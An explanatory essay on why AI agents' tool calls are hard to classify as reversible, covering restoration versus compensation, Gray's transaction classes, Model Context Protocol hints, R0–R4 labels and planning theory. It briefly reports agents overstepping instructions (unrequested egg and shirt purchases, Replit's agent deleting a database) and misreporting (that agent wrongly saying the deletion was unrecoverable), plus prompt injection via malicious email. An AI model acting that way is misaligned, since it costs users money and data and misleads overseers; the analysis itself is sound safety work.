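# Why the actions of AI agents are hard to sort into reversible and irreversible

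## What undoing an action means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to do things like run code, send email, edit records or place orders on someone's behalf, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent's mistakes therefore affect bank accounts, inboxes and databases, so the people who build and run agents have to decide which steps an agent may take alone. Under a common test, the agent goes ahead with a step if someone could undo it, and otherwise stops and asks a person.

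Sometimes an action clearly can or can't be undone. But people use "undo" for several different results, and the same action can be reversible in one sense and irreversible in another.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, but the agent buys it anyway. A similar purchase happened in 2025, when a Washington Post writer asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator spent $31 on a dozen and paid a person to deliver them, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The writer had walked away from the computer and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert, according to the first-person account in the NZ Herald.

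If the shirt's unwilling buyer cancels the order, the order usually won't disappear. The *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a published standard for purchases through agents, lists "canceled" as one of the statuses an order can have, along with "shipped" and "fulfilled". Every order also has a persistent web page where the customer can look it up.

The friend may mean that the money will come back. A refund could reverse the charge or grant store credit, but $30 of credit at a shop the user never chose is not equivalent to $30 returned. Cancelling the order does not by itself guarantee either kind of refund. Shopify's *Order Cancel Job Result* (2026), part of the documentation for its online shop software, lists refunding, restocking and notifying the customer as separate options of a cancellation.

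Or the friend may mean that the order will have affected nobody, which is much harder to achieve. The payments company Stripe notifies the seller's system when an agent completes an order and, by default, takes the payment immediately, according to its *Handle orders from agents*. By the time the user complains, a packer may have pulled the shirt off the shelf and another customer may have found that size sold out. In the egg case, somebody carried the eggs to the door, and a refund doesn't give that person back the time spent on the trip.

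### The terms, applied to the order

A tool call is one request from an agent to a tool, with its arguments (the details the agent fills in). Buying the shirt takes a single call. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, that call tells the tool to complete a numbered checkout session, with the payment details as its argument. Until the agent makes the call, it can cancel the session and release the stock. The protocol's *Checkout lifecycle* doesn't allow a completed session to be cancelled, so anyone who wants to stop the purchase after the call has to deal with an order.

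The state is the value, at one moment, of everything that a description of the world includes. Suppose that before the call the user has $200 in the account, the shop has four shirts in stock, and there is no order. After the call, the user has $172, the shop has three shirts, and there is one order. Another description might also include where the shirt is, what the shop knows about the user's size and address, and how much the user still trusts the agent.

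Whether an action has been undone depends on the effect boundary, which separates the effects that count from those that are ignored. If only the account balance counts, a full refund undoes a purchase, but if the time a worker spent packing the order also counts, nothing does. A claim of "exact" recovery therefore has no definite meaning unless the boundary is specified. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set explicit boundaries when they tested undo procedures on real software. For a small database, they compared the tables and rows before and after, and ignored how the file was laid out on disk.

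*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, separates the agent's context and beliefs from the state of the outside world. A developer can always roll back the former by cutting the context short, but deleting the purchase from the agent's memory doesn't stop the shirt from arriving. It may make things worse, since an agent with no record of the purchase could buy the shirt again.

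The principal is the person or system whose power to undo the action is in question. For the shirt, the principal could be the agent, the user or the shop, and whether the order can be undone depends on which one is chosen. A program that cancels an order through Shopify's *orderCancel* function needs permission to write to the shop's order records, which a shopper would not ordinarily have. The shop can cancel the order with one command, but the user has to email the shop, which may or may not cancel it.

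Restoration means bringing back the state that held before the action. Compensation is a further action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund or a correction. *Revisable by Design* puts the difference in algebra. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

where exec(*a*) is the change that carrying out *a* makes to the world, the circle means "after", and id is the change that leaves everything as it was. Doing *a* and then its inverse comes to the same thing as doing nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. The refund on the shirt shows how much the boundary decides here. It brings the balance back to $200, so for someone who looks only at the balance it is restoration. For someone who also counts the two lines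 on the bank statement and the handling cost to the shop, it is compensation.

A recovery route is a way to undo an action. In the shirt example, the shop could cancel the order before dispatch, the user could send the shirt back, the shop could refund the money and let the user keep the shirt, or the user could dispute the charge with the card company. These routes restore different things, and some depend on other people's goodwill. In Luitel's version of the story, the user disputes the charge. The retailer then shows that the order came through the user's account, and the agent's provider shows the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but they don't establish who should bear the cost. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that there are no standards for who is liable when an agent buys something its user did not intend, and that companies are negotiating the point one by one.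 Another said that if an agent bought him a blazer by mistake, he would probably complain to the shop and expect a refund. He might well get one, but that expectation is a weak basis for calling the purchase reversible before it is made.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set out what has to be true before anyone can claim to restore a state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, in a version history that the principal can reach or in a copy made before the action.
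2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The order comes closest to meeting the first requirement. The bank has a record of the old balance and the shop has one of the old stock, though the user can read only one of them. Waghmare and Sufi remark that an audit log may meet the first requirement but neither of the others. A shop's order history is a fair example, because it records in detail what happened but gives the user no way to change it.

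The order fails the second requirement for the user, and also for the agent if it has only the powers the user delegated to it. The shop or its payment company has the money, and only they can send it back. If the shop is the principal, the order comes much closer to meeting the requirement, because the shop can refund and restock on its own authority.

The third requirement fails at the moment of purchase, because an order is meant to tell an outsider something so that they act on it. Cancelling quickly doesn't help, since the seller is notified when the agent completes the purchase. A seller can set Stripe to take the payment later, so an early cancellation might come before any money has moved, but the seller has still received the order. Waghmare and Sufi judge a change that merely sets off a notification by whether someone can reverse the change itself, though they concede that the line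 between an incidental notification and an intended disclosure needs clearer guidance. Their rule does little to make an order reversible, because notifying the seller is hardly incidental to buying something.

So the user cannot restore the earlier state, which leaves only compensation. For a $28 shirt that is usually fine. The three requirements are strict, and most dealings between people would fail them. They fit best where an agent works in a private digital space, such as when it edits a file that somebody has a copy of. Even there, they do not guarantee that undoing an action is harmless. If the shop resets its stock count to four by copying in the old figure after another customer has bought a shirt, that sale vanishes from the count. Waghmare and Sufi rightly treat protecting legitimate changes that others make after the action as a separate condition, because a perfect return to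 the starting state would erase those changes.

### Why approval rules use the distinction

An agent that asks before every step saves its user very little work. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that explicit confirmation of every step is often impractical and warns that repeated requests over trivial actions could train users to approve everything. An agent can limit its requests by considering whether a step is reversible. Fixing a mistake in a reversible step takes only the effort of undoing it, so a person's attention does more good on the steps that nobody can undo.

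Developers' guidance follows this reasoning closely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for developers that encourages Claude, the company's model, to take "local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests". The instruction also tells Claude to ask the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse, affect shared systems or could be destructive. OpenAI wants its models to prefer easily reversible approaches, and ranks those the model can reverse itself above those the user would have to reverse. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply is to offer to archive them instead, which achieves nearly the same thing and leaves them recoverable.

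An automated reviewer may also have to judge whether an action is reversible. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace step-by-step approval in Claude Code, its programming agent, for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

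These rules clearly cover the purchase of the shirt. Anthropic goes further for payments. It recommends a separate instruction under which Claude never sends a payment itself, even after a person says they have approved it, and leaves the release to that person. Developers whose agents are meant to pay can drop that part and have a person approve each payment. The remedy, cancelling the order, is more awkward. OpenAI lists making payments, authorising large refunds and cancelling users' orders among the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight until an agent has proved reliable. Shopify warns that cancellation is irreversible and that a cancelled order cannot return to its original state. An agent that noticed its mistake and immediately cancelled the order without asking would be taking a second irreversible step to make up for the first. If the user had meanwhile decided to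 keep the shirt, it would have to be ordered again.

### Reversibility and severity

How bad an action is and whether anyone can undo it are different questions. Generating text uses up a little of the user's time and money, as OpenAI points out, and hardly anyone minds that the loss is permanent. The $31 eggs are a similar case on a slightly larger scale. Nobody can return them once they've been eaten, but the damage is a few dollars and some annoyance.

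A reversible action can also do serious harm. Suppose the agent had ordered seventy shirts, emptied the account, and obtained a full refund eight days later. If the rent was due on the fourth day, the refund came too late for the user to pay it on time. With an effect boundary wide enough to include the missed rent, the purchase was never really reversed. But a boundary that wide would make almost every harmful action irreversible, because harm already suffered can't be undone, and "irreversible" would then add nothing to "harmful". Waghmare and Sufi note that an action open to compensation can still cause serious harm first, and they decline to use reversibility as a substitute for severity. OpenAI likewise lists reversibility and financial impact as separate factors when it tells developers how to rate a tool's risk.

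Some schemes combine severity and reversibility. To grade harm in recorded sessions, Anthropic used a single scale from 0, a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. This works for finding the worst incidents, which tend to be both severe and permanent. But the scale has no obvious place for harm that is only one of the two, as with the eggs or the week without rent.

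The difference matters for approval rules. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets an agent act alone only when an action is low-risk and reversible, and requires explicit human approval when it is high-risk or irreversible. Because either condition is enough to require approval, buying the seventy shirts needs it however good the shop's refund policy is. Read literally, the rule also requires approval for every action with a trivial permanent effect, even the cost of generating a sentence. An operator who applies the rule therefore has to draw an effect boundary, whether or not the rule mentions one.

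None of these definitions settles what reversibility is a property of. The three main candidates are the kind of action, the situation, and the observer's model of the world. If it belongs to the kind of action, a developer can label "place an order" once and in advance, as *Revisable by Design* does when it assigns a class to each action available to an agent. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition from automated planning that ties reversibility to the situation: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. For the shirt, that could depend on whether the parcel has left the warehouse. If reversibility belongs to the observer's model, the verdict depends on which effects and recovery routes the person or system judging knows about. For example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's database and told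 him that nobody could restore it, but saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts.

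## The case for labelling kinds of action

The idea that reversibility is a property of the kind of action is much older than AI agents. Database engineers needed it to decide what a computer should do when a job fails halfway. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) sorted the actions of a database program into three classes, and the schemes people now apply to agents' tools resemble his.

### Gray's three classes

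A transaction is a group of actions that must either all take effect or all leave no trace. When a customer moves $50 between two accounts, the system shouldn't take the money out of one without putting it into the other. If something fails between those two steps, the system has to abort the transaction, and it needs a rule for handling each action it has already carried out. Gray's classes provide that rule in advance.

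Unprotected actions need no undoing. Gray's examples are working on temporary files and sending intermediate messages, and the system keeps no record of either. Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, are those the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Each leaves a log record of the old and new values, so the system can go back through the log and restore the old ones. Real actions are those nobody can undo. Gray's examples include operating cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. The system postpones a real action until the transaction has committed and can no longer abort, so a cash machine should hand over the notes last.

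Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could undo his entry by following the string back, but this did not revive the Minotaur, which was not a protected object.

In Gray's proposal, a programmer who defines a protected operation must also supply the procedures that undo and redo it. The "protected" label therefore records that the programmer has made the operation reversible.

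Gray also saw where the scheme stopped working. A travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel, and then the customer cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the travel agent can't abort it and has to run a compensating transaction, such as cancelling the reservation. Gray suggested that every booking should return the name of its own compensating transaction, which the system would store in case it was needed. As a last resort, that transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Real actions sometimes allow compensation too. Lindsay proposed compensating for a fired missile by reducing the recorded stock and sending apologies (*Jim Gray at IBM*, 2008).

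### Why fix the label in advance

The most obvious advantage of labelling kinds of action is that it saves work. Somebody studies a tool once, and after that each call needs only a lookup. Reasoning about every call afresh takes time and, if a person does it, brings back the approval requests that the rule was meant to reduce.

A security team can also read the whole list of labels before anything goes wrong, dispute an entry and correct it for every agent that uses the tool. An agent's reasoning about a call exists only once the agent has produced it, and the agent may reason differently about the next call. With labels, the same call gets the same treatment whichever model makes it and however well that model argues for it.

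The strongest consideration, I think it is fair to say on the labellers' behalf, is that the agent is the party under supervision.

An agent that decides for itself whether an action needs permission may fail to ask when it misjudges whether the action can be undone. Replit's agent was wrong about whether anyone could restore the database it had deleted. Outsiders can also mislead an agent. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, warn that models follow instructions in the content they read and can't reliably tell an attacker's instructions from the user's. A malicious email might convince an agent that a bank transfer is easy to reverse, but it can't rewrite a label stored outside the model, so the agent would still need approval for the transfer.

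### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program known as a server offers tools, and a client, the program that runs the agent, can ask the user before letting a call through. Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- Read-only: the tool does not modify its environment.
- Destructive: the tool may make destructive changes, and doesn't merely add things.
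- Idempotent: repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- Open-world: the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does and a tool for the agent's own memory does not.

The defaults are pessimistic. If a server leaves out the hints, the client should assume that the tool modifies its environment, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. A client might skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool and show a warning before running a destructive one. The maintainers concede that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

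A server's operator can also label tools falsely, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the protocol's schema reference says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted one. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during its review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The hints work best when the client already has good reason to trust the server, for instance when a company runs its own servers behind a login. Trust is a serious problem for labels that suppliers write for their own tools, but less of one for labelling in general, since someone else could write the labels.

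Even if the hints could be trusted, none of them indicates whether anyone can undo the call. "Destructive" comes closest, but publishing a post may be irreversible even though it destroys nothing, and a deleted file may be recoverable from the bin. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the hints don't specify an inverse action, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, or what compensation would cost.

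### Four classes and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* classifies actions by whether and how they can be undone. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. The paper's examples are setting a flag and creating a file, which can then be deleted. Compensable actions include sending an email, which the sender can follow with a correction, and booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. For irreversible actions, such as settling a financial transaction or deleting unique data without a backup, compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive.

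"Idempotent" is an unfortunate name for the harmless class. The paper's formula for it, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file and setting a flag both satisfy the formula, yet both change the world. The class is safe because the paper also requires its actions to leave the world unchanged. The Model Context Protocol uses the word in its ordinary sense, so a tool can be both idempotent and destructive.

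From these classes the paper derives a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (number of idempotent or reversible tools available for *T*) / (number of all tools available for *T*)

A task with eight tools, six of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio of 0.75. The paper calls this ratio a "structural property" of the task, known before execution begins. This is the most ambitious form of the labelling view, because an operator could compare two sets of tools for the same job and choose the one with the higher ratio without running an agent.

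The ratio ρ predicts less than *Revisable by Design* claims. The paper says that a run of *n* actions should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that would be hard or impossible to take back if the user's wishes changed. But ρ is based on the number of tools, and agents don't use their tools equally often. Suppose an agent has one tool for reading files and one for sending email, which makes the ratio 0.5. If its job is to read forty files and email a summary, it takes one action that is hard to take back, but the formula predicts at least twenty. The bound holds only if the agent uses the tools whose actions are hard to take back at least in proportion to their number.

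In the paper, a program uses the labels to decide how far to roll back when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and rolls back to just before it. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting over, while wasting 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and already correctly labelled, so the tests measured how useful correct labels are, but not whether anyone could label real tools correctly.

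### From R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Their scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes within the declared effect boundary | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside the principal's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
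| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers access, credentials, availability and physical changes | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

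If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. The classes describe what a call does when it succeeds as requested, so they don't cover the risk that the tool malfunctions. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

Database and programming tools range from R0 to R4. Viewing the changes a programmer has prepared is R0, and saving them as a new version is R1. Creating a database table is R2, because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind. A tool that can run any query that writes to the database is R4. Overall, 333 of the 536 tools fell into R0 and 115 into R4. Waghmare and Sufi made these draft judgments with AI assistance. If they are roughly right, an agent could use about three-fifths of the tools without interrupting anybody.

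R2 is the clearest gain over the hints. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a rule for translating trusted hints into their classes. Read-only tools become R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Of the remaining tools, the destructive ones become R3 and the rest R1. No combination of hints yields R2, because the hints contain no information about compensation.

### One tool, many actions

All three schemes start from the tool, but one tool can do very different things. *Tools* gives the example of a database tool called execute_sql, which accepts a query written in SQL, a language for instructing databases. The query might count last month's orders or delete them. If the tool is labelled R0, the agent can delete the orders without asking, but if it is labelled R4, the agent has to ask even to count them.

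Waghmare and Sufi warn that the first word of a SQL query isn't enough to show whether the query only reads data. Queries that read data normally begin with SELECT, but a SELECT query can also call a function that writes data. For example, if a company's programmers have written a function called close_account that deletes a customer's record, the query "SELECT close_account(4172)" deletes the record of customer 4172.

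Waghmare and Sufi propose classifying a call by applying rules to its arguments. Each tool starts with a base class that reflects the broadest thing it can do. An ordered list of rules then assigns lower classes to narrower forms of the call, and the first rule that matches applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class stands. They also advise that a rule should match a specific safe form, not merely check that dangerous words are absent. For execute_sql, a rule might lower the class only for a query that counts the rows of a named table and does nothing else. The call to close_account would match no rule and stay at R4. A tool that nobody has classified is also R4, unless trusted hints place it lower.

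This is a good reply because it keeps most of what made labels attractive. Anyone can read the rules, and the same arguments always give the same answer. In 738 checks, the software returned the expected class every time. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the rules themselves, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Writing good rules also takes close reading. During a review of the labels, an AI assistant recommended R0 for browser_find, missing an option that lets the caller name an output file.

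The drawback of the strict default is that a harmless query no rule anticipated gets the same R4 label as the destruction of the only copy of a record. For such a query, R4 means that nobody has shown it to be recoverable. That is a sensible reason to ask for approval, but it doesn't show that the action is irreversible.

### Facts outside the call

A strict default also can't help when a tool already has a label that is too low. Waghmare and Sufi found a case in their own list. Git, a program that keeps versions of files, saves each version as a "commit". They had labelled committing R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes it. In their tests, that worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost Git's markers of the pending merge. The tool's name is the same in both cases and the arguments can be too, but the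 cases differ in whether a merge was pending in the folder beforehand.

Closing a browser tab raises the same difficulty, because the command contains nothing about what someone had typed into the page. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. They conclude that a universal label based on the tool's name is insufficient.

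The right label for a call can also depend on the rest of the session. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers observe that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent has. Even the meaning of the open-world hint varies with the setting, since "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside a single computer. Waghmare and Sufi's software can take some of the session's history into account. Once an agent has read data, the software can raise a later call to R4 if that call might send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

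Designers of labelling schemes thus already grant that recovery depends on the deployment, the particular setting in which someone runs the tool. Gray could largely avoid this problem because a single system kept the log, could restore the old values, and hid a transaction's changes from other transactions until that transaction committed. A developer who writes a tool for agents usually controls none of this on a customer's machines, and can't know whether the customer keeps backups.

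Waghmare and Sufi let the customer lower an action's class by recording a reason, unless the action discloses information. To lower edits to a private file to R1, the customer must declare what gets saved, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts, and the software must receive confirmation of the copy before each edit. If the copy fails, the edit goes back to the stricter class. The same edit, with the same arguments, can therefore be R1 at one company and R4 at another.

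## The case that reversibility depends on the situation

Whether anyone can undo a tool call sometimes depends on facts that don't appear in the call, such as a pending merge or a missing backup. Researchers have an exact theory of such cases in automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *POLAR* takes its definition of reversibility from this field. Planning researchers study reversibility because an irreversible step can lead to a dead end, a state from which the program can no longer reach its goal.

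### States, preconditions and effects

A planning model has a list of variables, each with a fixed set of possible values. A model of the shirt purchase might have one variable for the cart (empty or full) and one for the order (none, placed or shipped). A state gives every variable a value. An action's precondition lists the values that certain variables must have before anyone can take the action, and its effects list the values it sets. Placing an order could have the precondition that the cart is full, and the effects that the cart is empty and the order is placed. Any variable that the effects don't list keeps its value.

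Chrpa, Faber and Morak gave the example of a truck on one-way roads in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (2021). Suppose one road runs from A to B, another from B to C, and a third from C back to A. Driving from A to B requires the truck to be at A and leaves it at B. The driver can undo the drive by going on to C and then to A. If no road led out of B, nobody could undo it.

If we add a rule that a truck may enter a place only when it is free, the driver can return through C only when C is free. If something immovable blocks C, the driver can still get from A to B but can't return. The precondition for driving from A to B covers only those two places, so someone who studies only that action can't learn whether it is reversible, because that also depends on C.

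### Reversible from which states, and by which plan

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a general definition that covers both versions of the truck. Let *S* be a set of states. An action *a* is *S*-reversible if, for every state *s* in *S* where someone can take *a*, there is a sequence of actions π such that

π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

Here *a*(*s*) is the state that results from taking *a* in *s*, and carrying out π from there leads back to *s*. Under the parking rule, driving from A to B is reversible if *S* contains only states where C is free. The question of whether the drive is reversible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which states are meant.

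The sequence π can use only the actions in the model, so the choice of principal matters here too.

An action is universally reversible if it is reversible from every state where someone can take it. It is uniformly reversible if the same sequence π, called the reverse plan, works from every state in *S*. An action can be universally but not uniformly reversible, such as a call to a tool that switches on a shop's sale banner. Undoing the call means switching the banner off if it was off beforehand, but doing nothing if it was already on, so no single plan works in both cases. *Revisable by Design* gives setting a flag as an example of a reversible action, but reversing it requires knowing the flag's previous value, which is the kind of information Gray's log was meant to keep.

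Researchers developed these ideas over about a dozen years. In 2008, Eiter, Erdem and Faber introduced reverse plans, which correspond to uniform reversibility. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba and colleagues studied universal reversibility, which means that an action can be undone whatever state it is taken in. They also devised checks for whether an action can be undone from only some of those states, and for whether it is possible to get back to a state at least as good as the original. The second check is closer to compensation than to restoration. Morak and colleagues later put the universal and uniform versions into one framework.

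In these terms, "this kind of action is reversible" means that the action is universally reversible. A developer who labels a tool R1 without conditions makes a claim about every situation in which an agent might call it. The inverse formula in *Revisable by Design* is stricter, since it requires one reverse plan that works in all situations and consists of a single action. The labelling view is therefore a special case of the situation view, and a supporter of the situation view can accept that some labels are right. Chrpa and colleagues say that universal uniform reversibility is common in existing planning problems. For example, anyone who can unload a package can undo loading it, and anyone who can turn a face of a Rubik's cube back can undo the original turn.

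They also proved a test for it. Suppose an action changes only variables in its own precondition, and every variable has at least two possible values. Then the action is universally and uniformly reversible if and only if it has a reverse plan whose steps involve no variables outside that precondition. The truck's move passes this test when there is no parking rule, because every step of the return trip involves only the truck's location. Adding the rule makes the move fail, because the return trip then also depends on whether C is free.

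Many of an agent's tools would fail in the same way. A program can delete a database row if the row exists and the program has permission. Restoring the row may depend on whether somebody made a backup, which the program doesn't need in order to delete it. Labeling the deletion "irreversible" in every case would also be wrong, because it can be undone wherever a usable backup exists. Like the truck example under the parking rule, the deletion is reversible from some states and irreversible from others.

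### How hard it is to check

With a complete model of the world, a program could in principle work out whether an action is reversible from a given set of states. For actions with a single, certain outcome, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description. The running time may still grow exponentially. Finding out whether a plan exists at all is equally hard.

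A short proof shows that checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning. It adds two actions to an arbitrary planning puzzle. "Begin" leads from a blank state to the puzzle's starting position, and "finish" leads from any solved position back to the blank state. Someone can undo "begin" only by solving the puzzle and then taking "finish", so a fast way to check reversibility would also be a fast way to tell whether any planning puzzle has a solution. Morak and colleagues found that limiting plans to polynomial length doesn't remove the difficulty, since checking for a reverse plan is then harder than looking for an ordinary one.

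These results describe the worst case, and the checks researchers have run were often quick. Daum and colleagues report that existing planning programs often handled the problem well, both on standard benchmarks and in an application for managing cloud computers. A developer of agents is more likely to be stopped by the lack of a model of the agent's environment, because nobody has a full list of the variables, preconditions and effects for a customer's email, files and bank account.

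### From single actions to whole tools

Planners usually describe actions in general form. "Load package *p* into truck *t*" is an action schema, and filling in a particular package and truck gives a single action. A schema is much like an agent's tool, and a single action is like one call with its arguments, though the comparison is poor for a tool like execute_sql, whose argument is itself a small program. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (July 2026), Morak, Chrpa and colleagues examined how the theory applies to schemas.

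Their most general question is whether a schema is reversible in every situation that satisfies some condition φ, however many packages and trucks there are. This is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in all cases, even if the same reverse plan has to work each time. The undecidability comes entirely from allowing φ to be any statement in first-order logic, the standard logical language with "for all" and "there exists". If no situation can satisfy φ, the schema automatically counts as reversible under φ. A program that always gave the right answer would therefore have to recognise conditions that can never hold, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no program can do this in general.

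The problem becomes decidable if the list of objects is fixed in advance, because a program can then write out every possible action and check each one. But the number of actions can grow exponentially, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the program may need an exponential amount of memory.

The result for unconditional claims is much more encouraging. Checking whether a schema is universally and uniformly reversible is no harder than checking a single action, because a reverse plan that works for one package and one truck in every state works for all packages and trucks. The problem is in PSPACE, and in the easier class NP if the reverse plan has to be reasonably short. Morak and colleagues assume here that different parameters always stand for different objects, so a truck never "moves" to the place where it already is.

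This partly supports the case for labels. If a tool is reversible in all situations by the same method, a developer with a good model can establish that once and write it down. But conditions make the general question undecidable, and most real tools seem to need some.

### When the undo might fail

The theory described so far assumes that each action has one certain outcome, but in practice a cancellation may arrive too late or an upload may fail. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to actions with several possible outcomes, where the person or program acting can see which one occurred.

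One example is a room with a door and a window. An action called VENT opens both. Closing the window may break it, and nothing in the model can repair it. VENT is therefore only weakly reversible, meaning that it is possible to return to the earlier state from each of its outcomes, but not guaranteed. An action is strongly reversible if some policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current state, is guaranteed to lead back.

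Now suppose the window breaks only in a draught, so closing it is safe once the door is shut. Whether someone can strongly reverse VENT then depends on the starting state. If the door and window were both closed at the start, they can shut the door first and then the window. If the door was open at the start, the model has no action that opens the door alone, so returning to that state requires closing the window while the door is open, which could break the window.

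Weak reversibility alone can give little assurance that an action can be undone in practice, so it is a poor reason to let an agent delete a file. Med and colleagues describe a bowling alley where a machine sets all the pins upright. Rolling a ball weakly reverses the machine's action, because the ball could happen to knock down the same pins that were down before.

Strong reversibility also assumes what planners call fairness, which means that if someone keeps taking an action forever, each of its possible outcomes keeps occurring. In the example, the door sometimes stays open when someone tries to shut it, but under fairness it will close eventually. This assumption is reasonable for a sticky door, but much less so for a shop that has refused a refund, since the shop may refuse the hundredth request as well. Strong reversibility doesn't guarantee that an action can be undone if repeated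 attempts fail for the same underlying reason.

Checking whether an action is guaranteed to be reversible (strong reversibility) is harder than checking whether it can possibly be reversed (weak reversibility). Med, Morak and colleagues proved in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (2025) that checking weak reversibility is still PSPACE-complete, while checking strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty of finding one guaranteed policy for all starting states is still an open question, but it lies between EXPTIME and the potentially harder class NEXPTIME. Part of the problem is that a policy depends only on the current state. If two starting states can lead to the same state partway through the undo, that state doesn't indicate which one to restore.

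### What it costs to take back an order

A guaranteed undo may still be too expensive to be worth attempting. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assign a cost to every action and ask how much it costs to return to the earlier state. Their running example is a shopping agent.

The agent can search for an item, add it to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel an order that hasn't shipped, or return an item that has. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item can fail because the product becomes unavailable first, and the agent then has to search again.

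Suppose the agent has an item in the cart and places the order. To undo this exactly, it has to end up with an item in the cart and no order.

- If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it (1), searches for an item (1) and adds it to the cart (1). The total is 3.
- If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item (10), searches (1) and adds (1). The total is 12.

An agent deciding whether to place the order has to allow for both outcomes, so Canonaco and colleagues put the best-case cost of reversal at 12. "Best case" here means that every step of the recovery succeeds, not that the order hasn't shipped.

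Each time the final step fails, the agent has to search and add again, which costs another 2. After *n* failures the total cost is 3 + 2*n* or 12 + 2*n*. Since *n* can be any number, the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Under fairness the agent eventually succeeds, so placing the order is strongly reversible, but nobody can say in advance what the reversal will cost.

In the model, undoing the earlier step of adding the item to the cart always costs 1. The agent removes the item if it went into the cart, or searches again if it became unavailable. Neither recovery step can fail, so the cost cannot exceed 1.

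The unlimited cost comes from putting an item back in the cart, the only step in this model that can fail. A shopper who never wanted the shirt wouldn't need that step. Cancelling and returning always work, so if the agent could stop once the order was gone, the cost would be 1 or 10. Daum and colleagues' weaker requirement, a state at least as good as the original, would suit this shopper better than exact restoration. A shopper who had spent an hour finding the last shirt in the right size might still want it back in the cart.

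The model's standard for reversibility is also loose in some ways. Any suitable item counts as a candidate, so the agent can "restore" the cart with a different shirt, and the model has no variable for what the seller learned from the order. A model with different variables could classify the same action differently.

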